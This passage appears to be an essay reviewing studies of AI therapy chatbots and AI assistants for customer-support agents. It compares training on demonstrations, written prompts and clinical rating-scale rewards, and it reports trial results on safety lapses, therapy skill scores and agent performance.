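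To find out whether the hand-written dialogues mattered, researchers would have to give another group a chatbot that hadn't trained on them. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a small trial that made a similar comparison, between a different AI therapy app and ChatGPT. In that trial, 62% of the people assigned to ChatGPT completed every session, compared with 39% of those assigned to the therapy app. Completion rates don't measure whether people got better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a specialised system will outperform a general one. Jacobson's team plans to compare Therabot with human therapists. As of August 2026, Therabot was still available only in research studies (Valley News, 2026).

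The trial provides even less evidence about norms, because a therapist could relieve a patient's depression while making the patient dependent on her, and a symptom questionnaire would show only the improvement. The patients' ratings of the bond have the same weakness, since patients may like a therapist whose conduct would appall her colleagues.

The staff's interventions while reading the conversations are more informative. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so there was about one correction for every 2,000. That rate is low, but it covers only lapses serious enough for staff to contact the user, and would leave out subtler ones such as a slightly cold reply.

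### Medical advice from a therapist

Some users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease in detail and asked Therabot how to treat it. Therabot assessed the symptoms and suggested treatments instead of telling them to see a doctor, a lapse the team hadn't foreseen. Jacobson considered the advice fairly reasonable, but the staff contacted these users and recommended they see a doctor.

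Human therapists already know to refer such questions to a doctor before they read a treatment manual, so there is little need for the manual to mention it. Dialogues based on the manual would then omit it too. The two years of safety testing also missed the problem, because the testers were looking mainly for replies that would make someone's mental health worse.

Nobody thought to write this norm down, though a single line such as "Refer medical questions to a doctor" would have stated it. A broader principle, such as staying within one's competence, might have covered the case without anyone having to anticipate it. Demonstrations could also have taught the norm, but only if a writer had thought to include one about a patient with a rash.

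### A prompted model and human peers

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) studied a system that relied on written instructions. Seven volunteers on an online support service, who had trained in CBT but weren't professional therapists, wrote a prompt telling a GPT model to follow the method in their training manual. They tested the prompt in 109 sessions about their own problems and met weekly for a year to revise it. When the model didn't ask about a user's values, for example, they could add an instruction to ask.

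The researchers replayed 27 public transcripts of sessions with human volunteers, giving the prompted model the users' original messages. Three clinical psychologists then scored both versions without being told which was which. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure that grades 11 skills from 0 to 6. The table gives the average scores for seven of these skills.

| Skill | Human peers | Prompted model |
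|---|---|---|
| Setting an agenda | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Pacing the session | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Focusing on key thoughts and behaviours | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Understanding the user | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Applying CBT techniques | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Collaborating | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Guiding users to their own conclusions | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Iftikhar and colleagues conclude that the model kept more closely to the method while the humans were better at building a relationship. The scores support the claim about relationships better than the claim about method. The model followed the steps in order and explained the theory at length, but the psychologists thought the humans applied the techniques more skilfully. One psychologist recalled a supervisor who told trainees to "paint by numbers" at first, sticking to the manuals, and to bring in their own personality later, which the model never did.

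The human volunteers made small talk, said things like "Oh wow...3 years?" and talked about their own lives. One told a user that her husband also came from a culture where men are expected to provide. The psychologists often found that this built trust, but they also saw sessions drift off the subject. The psychologists agreed much less about the volunteers' interpersonal skill than about most other skills (0.26 compared with at least 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement), so there may be no shared norm about how much small talk is right.

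Training a model on these conversations to make it warmer could also teach it to mention a husband it doesn't have. The volunteers considered giving the model a persona and decided against it. A developer would therefore need to add a written rule against such false claims or edit the speakers' personal details out of the transcripts.

The set-up may have made the model look worse at working with people than it was. The users had written their messages to a human, and the researchers gave the model whichever message best fitted the next step. No question from the model could draw out anything the user hadn't already told that person.

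The model also handled emergencies badly. When users mentioned depression or self-harm, it told them to seek professional help and ended the session, in one case answering repeated pleas with the same message. The psychologists agreed it shouldn't have tried to treat these users, but said it should have given them a crisis line number and that ending the session so abruptly amounted to abandonment. The human volunteers made the opposite mistake and carried on without referring anyone. One treated self-harm as a common response to stress.

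Therabot failed to refer users who needed a doctor, while the prompted model referred people in a way that could have hurt them. Neither fully followed the norm that professionals should recognise the limits of their competence and not abandon the person when they reach those limits. Therabot's developers had prepared specifically for suicidal users. Hepburn explains in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that Therabot continues the conversation and shows a button for reaching a crisis line, while a staff member calls or texts the user.

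A newer study, reported in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026), found almost the reverse of Iftikhar's pattern. Its chatbot showed a great deal of empathy in live sessions but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual. The coldness that Iftikhar's psychologists noticed may have come from one prompt, an older model or the replayed transcripts, so it isn't good evidence that written instructions make a model cold.

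### Rewards from a clinical rating scale

Supervisors already use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale to grade human therapists, so a developer can also use it to train a model. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, did this without any recordings of therapists:

1. Two licensed practitioners rated 116 conversations between language models playing therapist and patient.
2. The researchers gave another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scale and some examples of each skill, and checked its scores against the practitioners'. The average rank correlation was 0.56.
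3. A small model, Qwen3-4B, held several conversations with each simulated patient. There were about 13,000 patients, each with their own beliefs and troubles.
4. Claude scored each conversation, and the researchers used the scores as rewards in training.

The reward for a conversation was

reward = Σ wᵢ × (scoreᵢ / 6) − Σ λⱼ × failureⱼ

The first sum covers nine skills, each with a weight w. The second covers four safety failures, such as ignoring a crisis or giving a medical opinion. Each failure counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and λ is its penalty. If every weight is 1/9 and every penalty is 0.25, a conversation that scores 3 on every skill but includes an ignored crisis gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

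Practitioners who didn't know which model they were rating gave the original model an average score of 0.10 out of 1 and the trained model 0.60. The average rate of safety failures fell from 38% to 20%. Before training, the model mostly offered general reassurance. Afterwards, it asked what thought had gone through the patient's mind, or proposed a small experiment for the week and checked whether the patient was willing.

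That is a large gain from a written scale, but larger models reached the same level with only a prompt. Claude scored o3-mini at 0.65 and Llama 4 Scout at 0.61, compared with 0.59 for the trained model. The training may have taught the small model to do what a larger one can do when given a page of instructions.

Huang and colleagues left two of the scale's 11 skills out of the reward because the practitioners agreed too little about them. These were guided discovery (leading patients to their own conclusions through questions) and the application of CBT techniques. In the table above, human volunteers beat the prompted model by the widest margin on guided discovery. Physicians who write a rubric may omit a norm because they don't think of it, but here the experts had named the skill and the researchers still couldn't reward it.

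Leaving out the unreliable score was reasonable, since the score would have added noise. But the poor agreement doesn't show that nobody can judge guided discovery. Both practitioners rated only a fifth of the conversations, about 23, and each conversation had just five turns per speaker. Iftikhar's three psychologists read whole sessions and agreed well about the same skill.

The simulated patients had limits too. Neither the original nor the trained model gave any of them a medical opinion, so the penalty for doing so had nothing to correct. Therabot's real users brought up infections that its developers had never thought of, but a simulated patient built around anxious or depressive beliefs may never mention one.

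### What novices gained in customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a company that gave its technical support staff an assistant based on a GPT model. The assistant was trained on the company's past support conversations and suggested replies during live chats. On average, staff with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The newest and least skilled staff gained the most, and their language became more like that of skilled colleagues.

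This finding about language concerns something closer to a norm than anything the therapy trial measured. It suggests that some of what distinguished the best staff was in the wording of their chats, and that a model could learn it and pass it on without a written guide. But novices who paste in suggested replies will sound more like the people the model learned from whether or not they understand why those replies work, so they might acquire tact or only stock phrases. Staff also counted as skilled if they did well on the company's measures, such as resolving problems quickly, and some could have done that by discouraging customers from asking for refunds.

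### Losses among the best agents

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024, involving 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. About half received an assistant trained on past chats and order details. It suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. They used the assistant in about a fifth of their chats.

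Access to the assistant cut the time to identify a problem by 7.9% and the total length of the chat by 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change, probably because the assistant gave agents no new powers to solve problems.

The effect on ratings was small on average but varied widely between agents. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into five groups by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment.

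| Agents' earlier ratings | Estimated effect of access on ratings |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | No clear effect |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 |

Customers of the highest group were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem, by 0.9 percentage points.

These differences may be exaggerated. Some agents are in the lowest group because they had an unlucky month, and their ratings will recover with or without an assistant. Some agents in the highest group will likewise fall back. Comparing agents who had the assistant with agents from the same group who didn't should correct for this. But in the lowest group, ratings rose by 0.80 among agents with the assistant, and its estimated effect was 0.81. That would mean similar agents without it didn't recover at all, which is surprising in a group chosen for its low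 ratings.

The best agents also did worse on measures other than ratings. When they used the assistant, they took about 9% longer to reply over the whole chat, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues think the assistant led the best agents to spend more time in other chats, leaving customers waiting. The delays appeared in the later stages of a chat, after the assistant had done most of its work, which fits this explanation better than bad suggestions would.

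The suggestions could still have been worse than what the best agents would have written. Ni and colleagues checked whether the assistant identified the right category of problem, and found that it did about as often for the best agents as for the worst. That check would have missed a reply that named the right problem but sounded curt, whereas a blind comparison of the suggested replies with the agents' own would have caught it.

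The Alibaba experiment also comes unusually close to comparing written guidance with a system trained on conversations. All agents, with or without the assistant, could search a library of standard procedures and ready-made replies, so the assistant improved speed and ratings among people who already had a written guide. But agents had to search the library by keyword, whereas the assistant's suggestions appeared without a search. Alibaba could have separated the effect of automatic display from the effect of training on conversations by giving a third group of agents a tool that automatically displayed the right page of the procedures.
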